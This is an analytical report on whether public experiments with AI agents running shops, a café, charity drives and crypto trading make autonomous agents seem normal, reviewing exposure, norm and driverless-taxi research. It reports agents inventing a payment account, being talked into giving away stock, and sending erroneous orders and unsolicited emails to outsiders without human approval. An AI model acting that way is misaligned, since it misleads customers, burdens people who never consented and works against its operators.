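# Do Public Experiments with AI Agents Normalize Machines Handling Money and People?

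## The experiments and the charge against them

Since 2025, several companies and at least one nonprofit have put AI systems in charge of real money, customers and, in two cases, employees, and have publicly reported what happened. Some systems have run a snack shop in an office, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Others have raised money for charity or traded cryptocurrency. The sums are mostly small and the reports are often funny. One system sold metal cubes at a loss, and another ordered 6,000 napkins for a tiny café.

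Among other objections, critics argue that people who repeatedly watch software shop, pay and manage staff come to see the arrangement as ordinary, so companies selling such software meet less resistance from customers, employers and regulators. Defenders reply that a small public trial is the responsible way to find out how the software fails.

### Agents, field experiments and normalization

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser, a phone line or a payment card. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Researchers' definitions vary. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning software that makes its own plans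 in settings where the same action can have different results.

They also rank such software on five levels by how much control people keep. At the lowest level, a language model produces text and has no influence on what the program does next. A "router" lets the model choose between paths that a programmer wrote, and a "tool call" lets it decide how a function runs. In a "multi-step agent" the model chooses which function to use, when to use it and whether to carry on, but people still decide which functions exist. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it. Based on their operators' descriptions, the agents in the shops described below are multi-step agents, because people decide what tools they get.

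An agent field experiment is a trial in which an agent acts in the real world, with real money or people, and its operators report what happened. This excludes simulations such as Vending-Bench, a test by the startup Andon Labs in which a language model runs an imaginary vending business. It also excludes companies that let agents deal with customers but publish nothing about it. The word "experiment" is looser here than in economics, where researchers usually compare a treated group with an untreated one. Andon Labs calls its San Francisco shop a "controlled experiment", but the controls it lists are formal employment, guaranteed pay and legal protection for the staff, not a second shop with a human manager for comparison.

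Normalization is the process by which a practice comes to seem common, acceptable or both. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what people approve of. The two can differ, as when people think jaywalking is common but wrong.

### Six experiments

The best-documented case is a small store that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had one of them run in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. *Project Vend*, the company's own account, describes a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, use an email tool, keep notes, chat with customers and set prices.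 It chose the stock and haggled with Anthropic's employees, and it lost money. Anthropic ran the trial because it believed that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without help, and that a simulation could show only so much.

Project Vend is a borderline case under the definition. The customers and the cash were real, but the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs, which set up the shop with Anthropic, played the wholesaler without telling the model.

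In December 2025 the public heard about a similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the agent's task was to order stock, set prices and turn a profit. Reporters tried to fool it, and Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that they got its entire inventory for free. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* repeats the *Journal*'s summary, which includes a free PlayStation and a live fish.

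Andon Labs then moved on to businesses with staff. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, opened on 1 April 2026, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The agent had a budget of $100,000, and Andon Labs separately committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month ($270,000 in total). By August the agent had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires. The Stockholm café followed in mid-April. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and began with a little over $21,000. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

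The two remaining cases are AI Village and Alpha Arena, neither of which involves a shop. The nonprofit Sage has run AI Village since April 2025. In it, a group of agents pursue shared goals, such as raising money for charity, while the public watches. In Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave each of several language models $10,000 to trade in cryptocurrency markets and published the results as a contest.

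| Experiment | Operator | Dates | Money at stake | People affected | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic with Andon Labs | About a month, spring 2025 | Stock and cash of one mini-fridge shop | Anthropic employees, as customers | Andon Labs staff, who restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler |
| *Wall Street Journal* vending machine | Anthropic with Andon Labs | Reported December 2025 | Stock and cash of one machine | Newsroom staff | The people who stocked it by hand |
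| AI Village | Sage | Since April 2025 | Donations to charity | Donors; strangers who received emails | Sage staff |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Nof1 | October to November 2025 | $10,000 per model | Other traders in the market | Nof1, which put up the money |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Opened 1 April 2026 | $100,000 budget, plus the rent | Employees, job applicants, artists, contractors, customers | Andon Labs, which reviewed the one dismissal and says it would block illegal or unethical decisions |
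| Andon Café | Andon Labs | Opened mid-April 2026 | Budget of just over $21,000 | Baristas, suppliers, customers, police and permit offices | Andon Labs, though mistaken orders went out without prior human approval |

Sources disagree about whether Andon Labs, the company behind the shops, is part of Anthropic. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* calls it an "arm" of Anthropic. Anthropic describes it as a partner company that evaluates AI safety, and Brooks reports that it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The café runs on a Google model, which fits better with Andon Labs being a separate company.

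As the table's last column shows, people could intervene in every one of these trials, but public accounts often leave them out. Fortune (2026) describes the premise of the office machine as an agent running a business "with no human input", although people bought, delivered and shelved everything it sold. Andon Market's website advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and prints a slogan signed by Luna as owner, although Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. When the shop dismissed a worker in August 2026, Free Press Journal ran the headline *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, but in the article, people at the lab prompted the agent, reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* has the same gap between headline and text. Someone who reads only the headlines gets the impression that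 agents already act alone and doesn't learn about the safeguards.

### Who makes the charge

*Prepare for That Stupid World* (Ploum, 2025), a short blog post attacking the *Wall Street Journal*'s video about its vending machine, is the clearest signed statement of the normalization charge. Ploum, a writer and engineer who publishes under that name, argues that automatic snack machines have worked for nearly a century, that a chatbot makes them more expensive and less reliable, and that people still have to fill them. He therefore thinks the video cannot really be about vending, and that it normalizes the idea that "even if it is completely stupid, AI will be everywhere, get used to it!" He finds the same message in the closing advice of an Anthropic employee, who tells the journalists that they should probably prepare for such a world.

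In the terms above, this is a claim about a descriptive norm. Ploum accuses the video of making chatbots seem inevitable, not likeable, and he fears it will lead to resignation. He offers no evidence about what viewers concluded and says nothing about regulators or safeguards.

Some of the sharpest wording comes from anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In a discussion of Ploum's post, one called talk of inevitability a way to "manufacture consent". Others defended the machine as a red-team exercise, a test in which people try to make a system fail, so the giveaways were what the testers wanted. Andon Labs explained that it did not want a future of AI-run shops but believed it was "coming regardless". In another thread, when Andon Market opened, commenters compared this reasoning to the "Torment Nexus", a 2021 joke about a technology company that proudly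 builds something a science-fiction author had invented as a warning. Most comments in that thread, though, are complaints about publicity, wasted money or the position of the staff, and have little to do with public attitudes.

Named critics come close to making this charge but do not make it. Zac Cadwalader, in Sprudge's *They're Testing Out AI Middle Management At Coffee Shops*, wrote of the Stockholm café that "We're beta testing human subservience". His complaint is that nobody needs a real café with real employees to discover that an AI boss raises ethical problems. He does not say that customers will come to approve of it. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, told Brooks that the café was like "opening Pandora's box". His explanation concerns liability, such as who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning, rather than the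 precedent the café might set. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, wrote that the shop, stunt or not, might be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do. That forecast could come true even if the shop does nothing to bring it about.

### The charge as five claims

None of these writers sets out the full causal argument. Assembled from Ploum's sentence, the commenters' additions and the wider worry about rules, it has five links:

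1. Many people see the experiments.
2. Small stakes, humour and human names make the experiments look harmless.
3. Viewers come to find autonomous agents common or acceptable.
4. That acceptance carries over to agentic products, meaning commercial services in which an agent buys, pays, hires or schedules for a customer or a firm.
5. Firms and regulators demand fewer safeguards, such as human approval, the rule that a person must agree before an agent's action takes effect.

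An argument that depends on five claims in sequence is weaker than any one of them. If a reader thinks each claim is 70 percent likely, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. The number is only an illustration, but it shows why agreeing with one claim, usually the one about humour, does little to establish the whole argument. The argument may not need every claim, though, because a few hundred executives and officials who follow the experiments closely could relax their own rules without the general public noticing anything. The size of the audience hardly matters for them.

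Public awareness of the experiments is the easiest thing to measure. A survey of a representative sample could ask whether respondents have heard of an AI that ran a shop or a vending machine, and what they remember. If few people outside the technology press have, the argument that the experiments normalize such agents would fail for the general public. Coverage has been wide. Andon Market's website lists the *New York Times*, *USA Today*, NBC News and the local station KRON4, and claims the *Times* front page. Barmann concedes that by writing about the shop he is doing its operator a favour. But the list of outlets doesn't show how many people saw the coverage. Visiting the shop doesn't guarantee exposure either, because a visitor has to know that an agent is in charge. Axios met some customers who had come for the AI and others who found out at the door. Business Today's *No human here,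 AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) claims that most of the café's customers drink their coffee and leave without a second thought, but this is the outlet's impression and is not based on a survey.

There is plenty of material for the claim about harmlessness. Anthropic captioned a picture of its shop "The future as a mini-fridge". All three shopkeeping agents have human names, and an Andon Labs employee refers to the one in Stockholm as "she". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, describes suppliers who stop replying and tools that break as "messy, human problems". Some of the humour comes from the press, however. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Joanna Stern, the *Journal*'s reporter, covers most consumer technology playfully.

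Researchers could test whether any of this lowers people's sense of danger by randomly splitting readers into two groups and giving both the same list of an agent's errors. One group would read a version with a name and jokes, the other a version in the language of an accident report, and both would rate how risky the agent seems. The claim would fail if the ratings were the same, and fail more badly if the funny version made readers more wary. That is quite possible, since an agent that gives away a PlayStation does not look fit to handle money. Ploum has an answer to this, because the trap he describes is the lesson that AI is bad but amusing and therefore needs improving, which makes each failure a reason to carry on. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. After admitting that it would not hire Claudius, the company wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better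 tools and models could fix most of what went wrong.

"Small stakes" describes the vending machines better than it describes Andon Market, where the operator's rent bill alone is more than $250,000 and people can lose their jobs.

Testing the claim about acceptance would require surveying the same people before and after they saw an experiment, along with a similar group that saw nothing. The surveys would have to ask separately how common agents are and how acceptable they are. A rise in acceptance among the viewers alone would support the claim, and no change or a fall would count against it. Visitors' remarks cannot replace such a study, because people who go out of their way to see an AI-run shop differ from people who don't. The remarks are also mixed. A customer in Stockholm told Brooks that it was nice to see someone push the boundary, while a commenter on Hacker News reported hostile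 online reviews of the San Francisco shop.

The people who run the experiments do show something like habituation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that after six months the office vending machine did so well that it became "a bit boring". Within about a year of the first fridge, his company had gone from selling snacks to employing staff. That may simply be how a testing company works, since it learns nothing new from a test that every model passes. It isn't evidence about the public, but it does show how quickly people who see a strange arrangement every day can get used to it.

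The argument also requires acceptance of agents to carry over from shops to other settings. A person might enjoy haggling with an agent over a hoodie and still refuse to give one access to a savings account. To support the claim, a study would have to show that people who know the experiments are more willing to authorise an agent to pay or hire on their behalf, or that companies mention the experiments when explaining why they bought such a product. Petersson has at least addressed the people who decide on such purchases. At a summit for chief operating officers, he told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better than the machine now does.

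Growing sales of agentic products would prove little about the experiments' effect without an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had run them. Mitchell and colleagues observe that vendors began to market and deploy agents at the end of 2024, months before Claudius made its first sale. The commercial push therefore cannot have started with the experiments, although they could have sped it up.

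If the claim about safeguards is true, at least one regulator's consultation, company policy or lobbyist's submission should cite one of these trials as a reason to drop human approval. A document that cites one as a reason for more caution would count against the claim. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is weak evidence of the second kind. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

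Andon Labs has itself predicted weaker safeguards. In its launch statement, which Blooloop quotes, the company said that no employee's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, but added "For now" and said that humans would eventually be unable to stay in the loop. This is a prediction, not a request to regulators. Petersson has also said, in an interview that Barmann quotes, that if models become more ruthless while they have the power to fire people, the result may be a future that humans don't want. The company's prediction would matter for the charge only if it became part of the reasoning of someone who writes rules.

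### Three other charges

Critics often mix the normalization charge with complaints that would need different evidence. The most common is that the experiments are advertising. Barmann sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing the startup behind it, and Ploum calls the *Journal* video "pure advertising" for the newspaper as well as for Anthropic. A commenter on Hacker News argued that an operator who wanted to learn whether an agent can run a shop would have kept quiet about the agent, because curious visitors distort the sales figures. Andon Labs says that it did not open the shop for economic opportunity, and both it and Anthropic have published many embarrassing failures, although failures can also attract publicity. This dispute is about motives, which do not determine whether an experiment makes a practice look normal.

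A different objection is that the experiments affect people who never agreed to take part. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that it is unethical to run trials that take up other people's time. His examples are the café's "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers, its unusable drawings for the police, and the unsolicited email that AI Village sent to the engineer Rob Pike in 2025. He wants a human to approve every outgoing action that affects someone else. Unlike the normalization charge, this objection depends on whether the people affected consented, not on how much publicity the experiment receives.

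Finally, some researchers hold that people should not build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and set out the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They warned in particular about systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, since those could override human control, and they preferred semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

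Mitchell and colleagues' argument is about the machines themselves, and it would apply to an agent that nobody outside the laboratory had heard of. It does not clearly cover the shops, whose agents, according to their operators, work with tools that people chose for them. Mitchell and colleagues published in February 2025, before Project Vend, so it would be wrong to list them among the critics of these experiments. Someone who accepts their conclusion might even welcome Project Vend as a public record of an agent that told customers to pay into an account it had made up and promised to deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer.

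## Whether seeing agents at work makes people accept them

The first three claims in the charge are about what the public sees and comes to accept. Psychologists have studied several ways that seeing something can lead people to accept it, but mostly with things like invented politicians, office software and driverless taxis. Their evidence can therefore only suggest how watching an AI shopkeeper affects people.

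### Familiarity, other people's behaviour and human names

People tend to like something more after encountering it several times, even if they learn nothing new about it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere-exposure effect in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence that people judge common words more favourably, feel drawn to people they meet often and like music they know. When researchers later pooled two decades of experiments, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which psychologists count as moderate. Squaring that figure shows that exposure accounted for about 7 percent of the differences in liking.

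Repeated exposure increases liking only up to a point. Simply Psychology describes a 2017 meta-analysis that combined 268 curves from earlier studies, each plotting liking against the number of exposures. Overall, liking rose, peaked and then fell. The peak comes at different points for different material. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work as showing a reliable effect after about ten presentations and, for some kinds of material, a reversal after thirty or more.

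The researchers' own four experiments come closest to news coverage. In each, between 88 and 144 people paged through 40 pages of an invented newspaper while monitoring share prices. Every headline mentioned a politician named Smith or Jones, and one of the two names appeared in at least 95 percent of the headlines. In a mock election afterward, participants preferred the name they had seen more often. The effect sizes that the researchers used to plan their later experiments imply that about 80 percent chose it after neutral or pleasant headlines, and about 63 percent after a balanced mix. After clearly negative headlines, the frequent name had no strong advantage.

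Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found a similar limit with smells. Repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant odours more agreeable, but not unpleasant ones. Young (2022), however, in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, reports on four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 100 people, in which participants liked frequently seen faces no better than others.

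The effect therefore supports the critics' case only modestly. Someone who watches one video about a vending machine has had one exposure, well short of ten, and the story is mostly about the machine losing money. People who follow technology news may well reach ten. But the effect is on liking, and a reader can like Luna while thinking that software should not employ anyone.

Seeing an agent at work can also change what people believe others do. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested how these beliefs, called descriptive norms, affect feelings about using AI. UK residents imagined being new analysts at a consulting firm who had noticed that their boss, or their colleagues, usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. In the story, they then chose one of the two, and the client disliked the resulting report.

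Participants felt more regret when they had gone against the office's habit, and also when they had chosen the AI tool over the analyst. Choosing the AI tool added less regret when using it was the habit. Whether the boss or the colleagues had set the example made no significant difference. Kornowicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which watching others use an algorithm did more to persuade people to use it than information about its accuracy. They mention home monitoring as a precedent for changing norms, since many people once found it creepy and now use it for children and pets.

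These findings support the critics' case better than mere exposure does, but the shops differ from the imaginary office, where the new analyst learned what most people in the same job did. Reporters cover an AI shopkeeper because hardly any other shop works that way, so a reader who takes the story at face value should conclude that the practice is rare. The story can still persuade readers that the practice will soon be common, which is what Ploum fears. Kornowicz and colleagues tested beliefs about what people do now, so their results don't show whether a forecast has the same effect.

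Designers of AI for shops do try to make using it seem normal. The Cambridge Service Alliance's *Conversational AI Agents in Physical Spaces* recommends that businesses use a "seeding strategy", in which customers see other customers using the system, because peer observation "helps normalize usage". The advice comes from researchers who watched garden centre customers use a touchscreen that answered questions about plants. The summary gives no figures for how well the strategy works, and the touchscreen did not spend money or hire staff.

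There is less evidence about human names and voices, and it does not show that they simply make people trust an agent more. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants completed a task together, and then an AI manager picked the "best player" for a bonus. Participants didn't know the pick was random, and they rated the manager before and after. The paper concludes that human-like looks change how people judge AI managers presented as male or female. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) reports that people apply their biases about male and female managers to AI managers too. If so, calling an agent Luna or Mona and referring to it as "she" could lower some people's trust and raise other people's.

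None of these experiments varied humour. The idea that jokes make agents seem harmless is plausible, but it rests on intuition.

### Driverless taxis before and after people try them

Driverless taxis are a closer comparison to AI agents than newspapers or smells, because they are AI systems that act on their own among the public. For *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues questioned 30 people in Guangzhou, China, before and after their first driverless ride, a 15-kilometre trip in a commercial taxi in late 2023. Trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to pay for such rides rose only among the men. The study had no comparison group, two experimenters sat in the car, and every ride went smoothly.

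The evidence on pedestrians is less clear. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 people repeatedly cross a road in front of driverless taxis for 20 minutes. Their abstract reports a significant rise in trust, but in the underlying statistical model the before-and-after difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.2), only in combination with how people felt about interacting with such cars (p = 0.01). The researchers asked about those feelings after the crossings, so growing trust may have caused the feelings rather than the reverse.

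A bad ride can have the opposite effect. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, questioned 161 people who rode a driverless shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, while an assistant on board counted the emergency stops. Abrupt braking worsened people's attitudes, especially when they imagined driving a car near the shuttle. The researchers also observe that manufacturers and operators invest heavily in public demonstrations to shape attitudes and encourage adoption. At least one industry therefore does what critics accuse AI companies of doing, though its demonstrations can also make attitudes worse.

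Much larger surveys show that people who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea of riding in one than people who haven't. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among past riders, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, against 5 percent of the rest. In a survey of 8,567 adults reported in *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala), 72 percent of past riders said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of others.

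Part of this gap must have existed before the riders took their first ride, because people who distrust driverless cars are unlikely to order one. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated than average. The before-and-after studies suggest that riding has some effect of its own, but they are too small to show how much of the gap it explains.

Batur and Pendyala also asked about control. Three in four Americans want to be able to take over a driverless car by hand if something goes wrong, and equally many want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a driverless car wanted both as much as people who hadn't, even though riders were about three times as likely to trust the technology and to support public investment in it. If the same holds for agents that handle money, a public that had grown used to them might still want human approval.

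People who know about driverless taxis but haven't ridden in one tend to be much less comfortable with them than people who have. Batur and Pendyala report that 81 percent of Americans know that driverless taxis exist, but only about a quarter would feel comfortable riding alone in one. The Daily Upside cites surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, in which the share of Americans who would trust a driverless ride rose from 9 to 13 percent in the year to February 2025, while 61 percent were afraid of one. Bishop reports that a year later, 71 percent told Pew they would be uncomfortable.

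San Francisco is the best case for the idea that living near a technology makes people accept it. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), published by a local political group, reports that support among the city's voters for letting driverless cars carry passengers rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent. GrowSF credits familiarity and the cars' safety record, but it has no comparison city and did not test either explanation. Asked for their reasons, 30 percent of supporters said the cars were safer than human drivers, which is a judgment about performance. A later *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, carried by the trade magazine Mass Transit, used different wording. In that poll, 42 percent called the cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings.

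Results differ in Los Angeles, where the taxi company Waymo also runs driverless cars. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* covers a survey of 1,280 county residents in spring 2026. Only 9 percent considered driverless vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey. But 23 percent considered them safe from harassment, compared with 17 percent for taxis with drivers, so residents judged the two risks separately. Only 5 percent had used a driverless taxi in the past year, so few had experience to draw on. In Denver, where Waymo was still preparing to open, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 58 percent of voters who had never taken a driverless taxi thought they were unlikely to, and 32 percent thought they were likely to.

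The comparison supports a narrow version of the charge, that people warm to a machine if they use it often themselves and it works. Someone who reads about a café in Stockholm is more like the 93 percent of Americans who told Pew they don't ride in driverless cars.

### When people watch an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust AI after seeing it err. Kornowicz and colleagues write in their review of this research that people punish an algorithm's errors more harshly than similar human errors, especially when the errors come early. One possible reason is that people expect machines to be perfect. News of errors can have the same effect. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which reports of an accident lowered trust in driverless cars, particularly among people who had liked them. These people then stopped praising the cars on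 Twitter.

Coverage of the AI shops is mostly about the agents' errors. Ryan reports in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that Luna scheduled nobody to work on the shop's opening day, wrongly told NBC News that the shop sold tea, and tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a "wall of shame" that a Stockholm barista built from the agent's useless purchases, including 15 kilograms of tinned tomatoes. Research on errors suggests that such publicity should make readers less willing to let an agent handle money.

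People may mind an error only when it causes them trouble, which could weaken that conclusion. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, older adults took several journeys in a self-driving vehicle, one of which included an unexpected stop. Their trust still rose from 7.1 to 9.2 out of 10 over the journeys, and it was 9.2 straight after the stop. Readers amused by a surplus of tomatoes have lost nothing either, but the baristas have to find room for them.

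The way companies explain failures may also affect whether people accept agents. Kornowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted algorithms more readily when someone described them as systems that learn. Anthropic presented its office shop's failures in much the same way, so this research gives some support to Ploum's complaint that each failure becomes a reason to carry on. A company may therefore lose less trust than its failures would otherwise cause, even if it reports them honestly.

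### Experiments with AI managers and other agents

A few studies look at agents or AI managers directly. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur and Liang, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults about agents with social skills, from chatbots to robots. Participants mildly tolerated such agents, but were far more willing to see them exist for other people than to use one themselves. That gap matters to the charge that public experiments normalize agents, because a company can put an agent behind a counter even if no customer asked for one, and needs only mild tolerance from customers to do so.

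Experience with AI also seems to change moral judgments. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) estimated that 43.9 percent of the effect of experience on how acceptable people found AI applications came through judgments of moral qualities, such as whether an application seemed risky, dishonest or unnatural. The confidence interval is 30.1 to 57.7 percent. This kind of analysis splits up a statistical association, so it cannot show that using AI made a given person see it as less unnatural. People who never found it unnatural may use it more.

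Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people make iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft. After each of three ten-minute rounds, a manager graded each player and set their pay. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, and its workers felt just as fairly treated and stayed just as motivated. A harsher AI, trained on the judgments of people who had watched recorded games, paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and were less motivated.

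Dong and colleagues think workers reacted mildly to the first AI because they did not take a low grade from a machine as disrespect. When a human manager delivered grades based on that AI's advice, workers again judged fairness by whether the grade matched their own view of their skill. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes and did not ask whether people came away more favourable to AI bosses in general. But it complicates the critics' second claim, that friendly presentation makes agents look harmless. People put up with worse pay because the manager seemed impersonal, so a company that wanted compliant staff might do better to give its AI manager no human name or sense of humour.

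### Reactions at the shops, and a study nobody seems to have done

Visitors are curious about the experiments, but that is little evidence that they approve. Nova News reports that the Stockholm café draws 50 to 80 customers a day. One of them, an AI researcher named Urja Risal, still had doubts after her visit. She told the news agency AFP that she hoped more people would meet the agent and think about the risks of an AI manager, such as what it would do if someone got hurt.

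Customers in San Francisco have treated Luna as someone to bargain with. Ryan describes one who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt, while an NBC reporter who tried the same thing for a candle got nothing. Haggling with an agent is fun, and it also teaches people that customers can talk it into things. The shop's hostile online reviews suggest less acceptance, but reviewers are no more typical of the public than visitors are.

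Ryan writes that Andon Labs aims to educate the public about where AI is headed. The company's founders say that they expect AI to manage manual workers before robots replace them, and that this seems "a bit dystopian to us at least". If visitors take in that message, the shop could make them more wary of agents, and critics would have to count that as a benefit.

No published study appears to have measured how these experiments affect people's attitudes. None of the research described above surveyed people about the vending machines, the shops, AI Village or the trading contest. One reason may be that the gift shop and the café opened only in April 2026. Surveying visitors should be inexpensive, since staff could hand out forms with the coffee. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes 884 pairs of questionnaires,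 filled in before and after a ride on a driverless ferry in Trondheim, Norway, during two months in 2022. If every customer answered, the Stockholm café could match that number in less than three weeks. A survey of visitors would still miss the far larger group who only read about the café.

### How many people the experiments could change

Even if the critics are right about how the experiments affect the public, the effect could be small. If, to use invented numbers, 10 million American adults saw coverage of the experiments and 2 percent of them became more accepting of autonomous agents because of it, that would be 200,000 people, or about 0.08 percent of roughly 260 million adults.

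No ordinary poll could detect such a change. GrowSF's survey of 802 voters has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, more than 40 times the size of the change. To move national opinion by one point, 26 of every 100 viewers would have to become more accepting. The example also leaves out viewers who become more wary. If 3 in 100 did so after reading about a machine that gave away a PlayStation, the net result would be 100,000 fewer people in favour.

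Small studies of viewers would probably miss a small change in acceptance. If a quarter of people accept autonomous agents and watching a video raises this to 27 percent, researchers would need about 7,500 people who had seen the video and 7,500 who hadn't to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Studies the size of the 30-person taxi trial can detect only large effects.

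Far more people learn about AI by using it. Batur and Pendyala estimate that 7 percent of American adults have ridden in a driverless car. That would be about 18 million people, or 90 times the number who change their minds in the example. Waymo alone was providing 450,000 paid trips a week by late 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Chatbots have many more users than driverless taxis. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help every day for a year has probably formed an opinion of AI that one funny article about a vending machine will not change much.

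Using AI does not automatically make people comfortable with it, either. In the Los Angeles survey, 59 percent of entertainment workers expected AI to destroy more jobs like theirs than it creates, compared with 36 percent of workers in other industries.

The charge is therefore weak as a claim about mass opinion, but it is more plausible for the few people whose decisions bind others, such as journalists, managers and officials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 managers follow the experiments closely and that 2 in every 100 of them decide to let an agent place orders without human approval. If each of them runs an organisation with 500 staff, 100,000 people now work under the looser rule. They meet the agent every working day, in an office where the boss treats it as normal. Kornowicz and colleagues described these conditions to their participants, and they are very different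 from watching a video about a shop in another city.

Most people learn about the experiments only from journalists, and the tone of the coverage makes a difference. In the mock elections, a name that appeared repeatedly in bad news gained little from being familiar. An official who reads about a badly run café might conclude that agents are a joke and need no rules, or that they need rules soon.

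Managers already hear about the experiments through their own channels. Ryan wrote his article for RetailWire, a retail trade site. He names speed as the main advantage of an AI manager, noting that Luna posted job adverts on several sites within five minutes of being switched on, and he gives a fair list of its mistakes. The Cambridge Service Alliance, whose researchers recommend letting customers watch each other use AI, has IBM and AstraZeneca among its industrial partners. None of this shows that a manager has relaxed a rule because of the experiments. A researcher could start to find out by asking the chief operating officers at the summit that Petersson attended.

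## Agents handling money, from shop budgets to payment products

The fourth claim in the charge is that acceptance carries over from the experiments to commercial products. Money is a good test of this because companies now sell services in which agents make payments, and their launches and investor announcements are public. The agents in the experiments had very different powers over money, and some could do less with it than the headlines suggest.

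### The office shop and the newsroom machine

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not pay an outside supplier, so it lost money mainly by selling too cheaply. Anthropic left the starting balance blank in the instructions it published, but it described the mistakes in detail. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although one of them told it they made up 99 percent of its customers. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid.

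Anthropic attributed much of this to the model's training as a helpful assistant. It added that an AI doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, because in some cases it only has to match human performance at a lower cost. If that's right, adoption depends mostly on price and performance, and public comfort matters much less than the critics think.

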